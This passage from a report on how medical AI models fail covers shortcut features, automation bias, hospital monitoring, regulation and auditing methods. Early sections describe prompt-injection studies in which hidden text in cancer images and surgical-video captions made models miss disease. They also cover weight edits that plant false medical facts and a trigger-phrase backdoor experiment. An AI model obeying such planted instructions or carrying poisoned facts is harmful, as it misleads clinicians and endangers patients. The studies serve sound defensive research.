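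The low cost and the failure of the benchmarks are more worrying than the size of the effect. A 4.8% increase does not support the headline's claim that the "whole thing" becomes compromised. The experiment did not depend on a secret trigger, so it is closer to training on wrong labels than to a language model backdoor, which needs one. In an experiment by Anthropic, for example, the planted documents contained a particular phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

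Propaganda has already reached a source of training data in a similar way. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training, held 37 English-language articles from the pro-Russian Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl has billions of pages, and if it had four billion, those articles would make up 0.001% of them, the same share as in the New York experiment. The articles were not medical, and finding them in the archive does not prove that they changed any model's answers, since developers filter what they collect.

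Someone with access to a finished model can make it give false information without changing its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert false medical facts, while the model still did well on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads a modified copy of an open-weight model could therefore miss the change if it runs only general tests.

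### Hiding instructions in an image

Models that accept both images and text can also respond to writing inside an image. In a *prompt injection*, someone adds an instruction that the user did not write and may not notice. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), using 18 images of confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They told the models to report that the organ looked healthy, placing the instruction in the accompanying text, the image itself or the image before it. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

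| Model | No hidden instruction | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or faint writing worked about as well as large, clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint writing worked less well on the two Claude models. As defenses, the team tried having a second model check the first one's answer and telling the models to behave ethically. Only the ethical prompt helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

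A shortcut is a misleading link that a model learns from its data, as the drain model did. This attack instead uses a language model's ability to follow instructions, which developers train deliberately. The two can overlap when the text is a false statement instead of a command. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on surgical video with a caption that falsely claimed there was no bleeding. All four became less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 100% to 77%, and o4-mini-high fell from 80% to 50%, even when the caption looked like ordinary device information.

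The tasks in that study included finding polyps and surgical sponges. Across all the tasks, misleading text that stayed on screen throughout lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning about bleeding, the false caption led the models to misdescribe the flow and amount of blood before reaching the wrong conclusion, so a surgeon reading the explanation might find it consistent.

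Writing can also get into medical images by accident. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024) call pen marks on real tissue slides "incidental prompt injection". Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested in these experiments. They may resist such attacks better, but a hospital would have to test this on the model it uses.

### Who could do it, and who would gain?

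| Method | Who has access | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the input | Doctors, insurers, companies running drug trials | Payment, fewer claims, a drug approval |
| Altering the training data | For language models, anyone who publishes online; for hospital models, people who supply or label the data | Spreading false claims, or preparing a later fraud |
| Hiding instructions | Anyone who supplies or intercepts an image or document | Extortion, sabotage |

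Money is the clearest motive for exploiting a model's wrong feature. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes how American insurers use automated systems to check billions of claims, while doctors and hospitals choose billing codes that are likely to be approved. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It recommended billing instead for the component conditions, such as high blood pressure, which are accurate codes for the same patient but change the insurer's decision.

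Whether this counts as a documented attack depends on the definition. Sam Finlayson argues in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that it does, because someone chooses the data to influence an algorithm, though he calls it technically boring. It is weak evidence about wrong features, because a refusal may come from a fixed rule that an insurer wrote rather than from anything a model learned. The 2019 article reported that nobody had yet found a more sophisticated attack in health care, and the later experiments on cancer images and surgical video were simulations.

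Hidden instructions require the least skill. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs, and that a malicious browser extension could alter what a doctor sends to a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals or hostile states could attack through the connection between the surgical camera and the model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) describes hidden instructions as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf. That seems right, since an attacker who poisons web text cannot be sure which model will learn from it, or when.

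Sceptics can reply that there are simpler ways to commit fraud. One is upcoding, or billing for more expensive care than the patient received, which requires no adversarial noise. Crespin (2024), in *Upcoding linked to up to two thirds of growth*, estimates that the rise in upcoding since 2011 was associated with $14.6 billion in American hospital payments in 2019. A criminal who can intercept a scan might find it easier to steal records or lock the hospital out of its computers. Finlayson thought it unlikely that people would attack diagnostic models to hurt patients. He noted that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, and few people seemed motivated to do it. In 2019 he also could not find an insurer or regulator that used image models to approve anything.

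Simple methods of fraud may stop working. If an insurer required a melanoma model to confirm that a mole needed removing, a dishonest doctor could start by sending a picture of someone else's mole. The insurer could catch this, because medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The doctor could then alter the right patient's picture, preferably in a borderline case where even specialists disagree. Doctors who would never submit a fake might still be willing to rotate the camera or send the most favourable of several photographs.

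Hospitals could detect digital changes by having the camera store a *hash*, a short code calculated from the image, when it takes the picture. If someone later altered the image, the code would no longer match. But a hash cannot detect changes made before the picture was taken. If an insurer relied on the skin classifier that gave inked moles higher melanoma scores, a surgeon could get more removals approved by marking the moles before photographing them. The images would be genuine, and surgeons have ordinary reasons to mark moles, so the insurer would struggle to prove that the surgeon had marked them to raise the scores.

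## Who notices when a model in use goes wrong?

Often nobody notices for years. A model that relies on a wrong feature makes a pattern of errors across many patients, and few people can see that pattern. Clinicians see one prediction at a time. Hospitals have the records to check a model on their own patients, but many check only some of their models. Treatment prompted by a model's alarm can also change the outcome the hospital would use to check whether the alarm was right. Regulators depend mostly on reports of single incidents.

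### Clinicians shown a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians recover when a model misleads them. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

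The clinicians judged two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an overlay on the X-ray that marks the areas the prediction was based on.

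Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps could have revealed the bias, because for patients over 80 they highlighted features such as low bone density that are not signs of pneumonia. But clinicians who saw the heatmaps did only about 2 points better with the biased model than those who did not, and that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up the whole loss. A heatmap shows only which areas of an image influenced the model's output, so the clinician still has to work out which feature in those areas had the effect and whether it is relevant to the diagnosis.

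An average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a model misleads clinicians in one case in ten, lowering their accuracy by 11.3 points in those cases, and raises it by 2.9 points in the rest. Overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, and a hospital that measured only the average would conclude that the model helps. The average would fall only if more than about a fifth of cases were affected. If the model were biased by age, the patients harmed would all be old.

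### Doctors who know the risk

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, even when it contradicts one's own evidence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* measures this almost directly. Twenty radiology residents assessed written breast-imaging cases. When they had classified a case correctly but the AI's advice was wrong, they still followed that advice on what to do next in 19.4% of cases. More advanced residents did so much less often, though the size of that difference is very uncertain with only 20 people.

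Training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had received 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, so if the whole gap came from the three with errors, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those.

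The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may be due to correct advice helping rather than wrong advice doing harm.

Warnings about particular cases may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three language models from different families rated the recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had a good chance of detecting them. The light would probably stay green if all the models relied on the same wrong feature.

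Clinicians do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI rather than a person. This may be partly because a second reader's job is to look for the first reader's mistakes. The AI still lowered final accuracy from 85.0% to 80.8%, because it flagged too many healthy women at the chosen threshold.

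Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed this literature and classed the evidence of harm from relying on AI as a signal, because it comes from single studies or from designs with important limits. In one of these studies, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. If AI use caused it, doctors may become worse at checking a model the longer they use it.

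### What false alarms hide

Frequent false alarms lead to *alert fatigue*, a lasting fall in how often staff respond appropriately to alerts. False alarms also make it harder to notice that a model has become worse, because staff have learned to expect them.

The first version of Epic's sepsis alarm had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12% at the University of Michigan, meaning that 12% of its alarms were correct. If alarms were independent, a nurse who saw ten of them would find all ten false about 28% of the time, even if the model had not got worse. Suppose a change in hospital routine then cut the PPV to 5%. The nurse would see at most one correct alarm in the next 20 about 74% of the time, compared with 29% before the change. One nurse's experience is therefore poor evidence of a fault that would be obvious across thousands of alarms.

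Missed patients are even harder to notice, because a model that wrongly gives a patient a low score raises no alarm for anyone to question. The nurses in Michigan who got the sepsis alarm paused had noticed how often it went off, not that it might rely on doctors' orders.

### How many hospitals check

Nong and colleagues (2025) studied how US hospitals evaluate predictive models. About 65% of hospitals used such models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check them, so hospitals that buy a model and lack the staff to test it are the least likely to discover a fault.

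A national survey from 2024 gives higher figures, though only half of the invited hospitals answered it. Among hospitals with predictive models, 82% had evaluated at least some for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after introducing them. But only 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias, and about one in five did not know whether they had checked any.

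An evaluation can also miss the fault. A bias check usually compares groups that appear in the records, such as men and women, and would not reveal that a model relies on a chest drain or a scanner. An accuracy check can mislead if it uses scores from the wrong period. A hospital that tested the old sepsis alarm using scores from the whole stay could have found an AUROC of 0.87, as Kamran and colleagues did, without learning that the alarm was no better than chance before doctors acted.

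### Twenty-two tests of Epic's tools

Hospitals can also learn from tests elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gathered 22 external validations of tools built into Epic's health records. They covered 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the average AUROCs:

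| Epic tool | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The averages from outside tests were consistently lower than Epic's own figures. For sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, they were below Epic's entire confidence interval.

Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and that some current ones can be adapted to each hospital. This objection is fair for sepsis, where the second version did much better, but many organisations kept the first version, so their patients did not benefit from the improvement.

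A lower AUROC also does not show why the model performs worse. The model may rely on something specific to the hospitals where Epic trained it, the new patients with and without the illness may be harder to tell apart, or the researchers may have defined the illness differently. The 22 studies also varied a great deal in design and patients. The review shows that hospitals should test the tool locally, but it does not identify which feature to suspect.

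### When the alarm changes the outcome

Local testing becomes harder once staff act on a model's predictions. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model flags 80 of the 100 ill patients and 90 healthy ones.

Now suppose staff respond to every alarm, and early treatment prevents half of the 80 ill patients from deteriorating. If the hospital labels patients by whether they deteriorated, those 40 are recorded as healthy and their alarms count as false, so the model looks worse because its alarms led to effective treatment.

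A hospital can also count false alarms as correct. Suppose the label depends partly on treatment, as the Sepsis-3 label does, and the alarms lead doctors to treat half of the 90 healthy patients for sepsis. If those patients meet the rest of the definition, the hospital counts them as ill and their alarms as correct.

| | Recorded sensitivity | Recorded PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the alarms | 80% | 47% |
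| Treatment prevents half the deteriorations | 67% | 24% |
| Alarms lead to treatment that counts as illness | 86% | 74% |

The model and the patients are the same in all three rows. In a real hospital, both effects can occur together and partly cancel out, so a steady figure on a monitoring report does not prove that the model still works.

Retraining the model on these records can make this worse, because the patients whom treatment saved count as healthy, and the model may learn that their warning signs are harmless. This is how the pneumonia models came to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. A hospital can avoid the problem by calculating scores without showing them to staff, but then no patient benefits from them.

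### How devices reach the US market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled medical devices, according to ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical equipment. Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device and requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

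*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the 510(k) route can pass gaps in evidence from one device to the next, because a manufacturer may compare its product with an older one that never had a rigorous clinical test.

The public summaries of FDA clearance decisions rarely contain enough information to reveal that a model relies on a wrong feature. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared up to July 2023 and found no assessment of bias in 91.3% of the summaries. Most summaries did not describe a study design, and those that did usually described a retrospective study, which tests a model on past cases. If those cases came from the same hospitals as the training data, the model could have passed by relying on a wrong feature.

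### Why an incident report rarely names the feature

After a device goes on sale, the FDA relies mainly on a database of incident reports called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers warn against concluding that these two were especially bad, since their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often each device is used.

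The reports lacked much of the information that could expose a pattern. The field for where the event happened was empty or marked "no information" in all 943 reports, so nobody could use it to see whether errors clustered in one kind of setting. In 73%, the report did not indicate whether a health professional had made it. Both reports classed as deaths described deaths unrelated to the device.

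Complete forms would not solve the main problem, which is that each report concerns one event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of a disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. The device may still be working correctly, since its estimate leaves a 20% chance that the patient doesn't have the disease. But if it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it that no single patient's case would show.

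The chest-drain model's fault would be just as hard to see in a report. A radiologist might take one missed collapsed lung for an ordinary error, and a doctor reporting one case doesn't have the other missed cases or a reason to check whether any of those patients had a drain.

Often nobody files a report. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The doctors have no reason to tell the manufacturer, so the regulator never hears of it. A committee found the fault in the UK's liver score while counting offers across the whole scheme, when it noticed how few went to cancer patients.

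### What recalls add

Recalls are also a poor guide to whether a model relies on the wrong features. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) were recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching incident report in the US database and no safety notice from 18 European countries. The reporting systems had therefore given no public sign of trouble with about half of the devices that were later recalled, or at least none that a search by name could find.

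The problems linked to recalled devices were sorted into broad categories, most commonly how people used the device (12 devices), its software (11) and its output (10). A problem caused by a model's reliance on surgical ink could fit any of these, depending on whether the person choosing the category attributed it to the surgeon, the program or the score.

Of devices with a published clinical study, 2.6% were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing. The studies may not be the reason for the difference. After Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences, devices with missing information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. Recall was more strongly related to whether a device combined software with hardware.

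An earlier study of a slightly different set of devices found a similar pattern. It linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. These are closer to the failures this report covers, but a measurement error can come from a faulty sensor as easily as from a shortcut.

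*Benefit-Risk Reporting* found lower rates of recalls and adverse events for AI devices than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. AI devices may be safer, since few are implanted or touch the patient, but their failures are also harder to see, so fewer may be reported. The data cannot separate these two explanations, and *From model failure to system harm* notes that the literature contains no reliable estimate of how often AI harms patients.

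### What the FDA is changing

In December 2026 the FDA gave ECRI a contract to build a public system for monitoring AI devices in use. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from volunteer hospitals, publish the results on dashboards and test some devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. Counting results across many patients addresses the main weakness of incident reports. The faults the dashboards can reveal will depend on how they group patients. At a hospital where most patients already had drains, the chest-drain fault would show up in separate accuracy figures for treated and untreated patients, but not in a single figure for everyone.

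The FDA is still collecting opinions on how to regulate generative AI, which includes language models. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA proposes ranking devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Because nobody can test every question a patient might ask, it suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first on general knowledge and safe behaviour, then under realistic clinical conditions.

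These rules do not cover some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support programs from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, a program must, among other conditions, not analyse medical images and must let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. FDA guidance from January 2026 describes which programs qualify and when the agency may choose not to enforce its rules on others (Legal 500, *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company*, 2026).

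The exemption assumes that a professional who can see the reasons for a bad recommendation will catch it. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is a reason to doubt this, although their models analyzed X-rays and so would not have qualified for the exemption. Written reasons may be easier to check than a heatmap, but they can also leave out the cause of the output, as they did when language models rated Black and White versions of a case differently.

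### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act will require more of developers than US law does, but these requirements do not apply yet. The Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it contains AI and needs an outside assessment before sale. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias, keep automatic logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor how it performs in use. The bias checks and logs are directly relevant to wrong features, because many of these features come from biased data and investigators could use the logs to compare thousands of predictions.

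The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

Until then, the Medical Device Regulation applies. It requires an outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers must monitor their products, report serious incidents and publish a field safety notice when they correct a safety problem. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This last requirement is meant to detect patterns, but it covers only incidents that somebody has recognised. Ren and colleagues found 179 field safety notices from European countries, covering 39 of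 the 903 devices they studied.

The AI Act also calls for the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness will not be enough.

### How heavy should the duties be?

Companies argue that strict rules also harm patients by keeping useful tools from them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access, discourage investment and give foreign competitors an advantage. It supports the FDA's idea of ranking devices by risk. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency had received more than 500 comments on its paper, with conflicting advice.

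In breast screening, a delay in introducing AI could mean that fewer cancers are found. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez describes, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. At those rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women would find about 140 more cancers with AI. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

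Regulators are considering simpler procedures. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that a full prospective study will not always be necessary, and that a developer could sometimes use past patient data instead, or run the device without showing its output to staff. In October 2026, American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, as RAPS reported in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

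Babic and colleagues think that some of the current reports burden manufacturers while providing little information about AI. They would prefer a quarterly update on changes to a model's training data and to the conditions in which people use it, along with checks on whether similar patients get similar results. Ren and colleagues suggest that, if weaker evidence before sale does lead to more problems afterwards, new devices should enter the market gradually and under closer monitoring until the evidence is robust.

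The critics have the better argument on monitoring. Lighter testing before sale is reasonable if someone will notice mistakes afterwards, but the American reporting system was not designed to detect this kind of mistake. The Swedish trial also supports the critics, because the case for using AI in breast screening rests on it, and very few AI devices have been through a randomised trial that large.

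## How can a wrong feature be found before patients are affected?

Auditors can test for a wrong feature fairly reliably if they already suspect it, because they can compare patients with and without it, or change it and see whether the prediction changes. Finding a feature that nobody suspects is much harder. Heat maps, the most common tool for this, have done badly in tests, and the newer methods still need a person to recognise what they find.

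### Before training: rank the recorded facts

A dataset can be audited before a model is trained on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a procedure from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It ranks the facts recorded about each case by the risk that a model will use them as shortcuts. A fact is risky if both its *utility* and its *detectability* are high.

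Utility is the amount that knowing the fact reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*),

where *Y* is the label, *A* is the recorded fact and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. In the chest-drain example, half the patients are ill, so the uncertainty about each patient is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a drain removes 0.62 bits of it, and knowing whether the true sign is visible removes 0.28.

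Detectability is how well a model could recover the fact from the image. To measure it, the auditor trains a separate network to predict the fact and calculates how much information its predictions contain about the true value. Where the disease affects the image, the network could infer the fact from signs of the disease, so the auditor trains one such network for each diagnosis.

Drenkow and colleagues applied this to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task is to tell cancers from harmless lesions.

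| Recorded fact | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest facts describe the photograph rather than the patient. An image's height is unrelated to cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The team had resized all the images to the same dimensions before this test, so the networks must have recovered the original height from other traces.

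These utilities are much smaller than the drain's 0.62. To test how much harm such a weak link could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, gave it a similar link to the label and trained models on the altered images. When they reversed the link in the test images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and real links rarely reverse completely.

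G-AUDIT can rank only recorded facts. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, note that ISIC 2019 images also show rulers and skin markings beside cancers, and colourful plasters beside harmless lesions. None of these is among the seven facts. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their procedure would have found the chest drains automatically, but the X-ray collection had no record of them.

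The ranking also can't separate a shortcut from real evidence. The true sign of a collapsed lung would score highly on both measures too, so a doctor has to judge each fact near the top of the list.

### Compare groups of patients

Once a model is built, the simplest check is to compare its performance between groups, such as patients with and without a drain. For a model that reads health records, the auditor should also count only the scores it gave before staff acted. This test revealed the problem with the first sepsis alarm.

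Brown and colleagues compared age groups in this way for three chest X-ray tasks and found that performance differed by about 11% to 22% per decade of patient age. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports pronounced gaps between demographic groups in a large general-purpose model across five collections of images. Patients can only be compared by group if their group is known, so the researchers had to leave out those whose age or sex was missing from the records, or whose race was missing in the two collections that included it.

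As with the cancer models in the FAIR-Path study, a gap can also have causes other than a shortcut.

### Change one feature

An auditor can test whether a feature causes the errors by changing only that feature in the image, as researchers did with surgical ink and with the left-right markers on COVID-19 X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure this effect with a *spurious score*. The auditor adds the feature to images that lack it and that the model has not assigned to the class the feature is suspected of triggering. The score is the share of these images that switch to that class. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as faulty if its score is above 0.85 and as sound if it is below 0.1.

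The chest-drain model would score 1.0. Every patient it classifies as healthy has no drain, and adding one to the X-ray would change every such prediction to "ill". Adding the true sign of a collapsed lung to the same X-rays would change none of the predictions.

To see how large the effect of a shortcut could be, Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, then trained a standard image network on the altered dataset. The network classified 87% of ordinary test images correctly. When every test image had the circle, accuracy fell to 28%, and the share of other lesions misclassified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%.

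The most direct test of whether a model relies on a feature is to change that feature and see whether the output changes. This works only for a feature that the auditor has thought of and can change without altering anything else. Drawing a circle on a photograph is easy, but making a patient's chest look 20 years older without also adding signs of disease is much harder.

### Change how much the network encodes

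Brown and colleagues developed *shortcut testing* for features like age, which they cannot simply edit and may be partly legitimate evidence. They gave each network a second task, predicting the patient's age. By adjusting the strength and direction of the training signal from that task, they could push the network to encode age more strongly or to discard it. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings of this signal. If the performance gaps between age groups widen as the networks encode age more strongly, the encoding is probably one of the causes of those gaps.

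| Task and training data | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness | p |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs, data skewed by age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, data balanced by age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The method showed a strong effect where the researchers had created one and no significant effect where they had removed the age difference. It also showed that a model for detecting enlarged hearts was less fair the more strongly it encoded race (correlation 0.47). Some of the networks trained for that test were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

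Brown and colleagues' test did not show an age shortcut in the acne model, but it did not rule one out. A shortcut seemed likely because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade. Varying the encoding of age did not change this difference significantly, and Brown and colleagues conclude that the cause does not appear to be a shortcut. However, the correlation for acne was 0.18, not much smaller than the 0.22 that they count as a shortcut in the first row.

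Shortcut testing needs a record of the suspect attribute, access to the training process and more than 100 trained networks, so a hospital that has bought a finished product cannot use it. It also detects shortcuts by their effect on fairness, so a test for age would miss a shortcut that harmed patients of all ages equally.

### Cover the part that matters

An auditor who suspects that a model uses the wrong part of an image, but does not know which feature it relies on, can cover the part needed for the diagnosis and test whether a model can still predict the disease. *Mask of Truth* did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a rectangle over the lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's sex, birth year and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.60.

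The researchers also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a small sample of the images. In those with the lungs covered, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which is visible when only the lungs are covered. The networks were therefore using information that a doctor would not or could not use.

The results for glaucoma, an eye disease, were harder to interpret. Doctors diagnose it partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the hollow, or cup, at its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The team trained networks on 1,345 eye photographs.

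| Part of the photograph shown | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc only | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

The networks scored best with the disc alone and close to chance without it, as one would hope. Heat maps highlighted the disc, but also the edge of the eye, where the three cameras used for the collection left different traces.

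The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc for either the healthy patients or the ill ones, but not both. With the smallest enlargement they tried, the AUROC of the networks trained on the disc alone reached 1.0. The networks may therefore have been judging the size of the disc and ignoring the cup. The enlarged area also showed a thin ring of surrounding tissue that these networks had not seen in training, so disc size may not fully explain the result. But the problem had not shown up in either the scores or the heat maps. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that used it could do worse for patients from groups that are rare in its training data.

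### What heat maps miss

When nobody suspects a particular feature, the usual approach is to look at heat maps. Some methods of making them calculate how much the output would change in response to a small change in each pixel. Others cover one part of the image at a time and record how the output changes. Heat maps can reveal that a network relies on a visible object in an unexpected place. *Mask of Truth* used them to show that a network was using pacemakers to recognise enlarged hearts.

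But a heat map may have little to do with what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks that had random weights or had been trained on shuffled labels. The maps should have differed greatly. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods for making the maps fully passed this test, and most produced maps that looked very similar either way. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without any training. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and two common methods passed its modified version of the test.

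Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such methods can reveal a shortcut that the auditor does not know about. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag in hand X-rays, and others that ignored it. A heat map could confirm that a network was using the tag if the auditor knew about the tag and looked at an image that had one. On images without the tag, the maps from faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell apart with confidence. Reliance on a blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. Some maps also gave a false alarm by highlighting the tag in networks that ignored it.

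The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. None of the explanation methods helped people who had not been told what to look for. Among those who had, only one method helped, and only for visible features. That method measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

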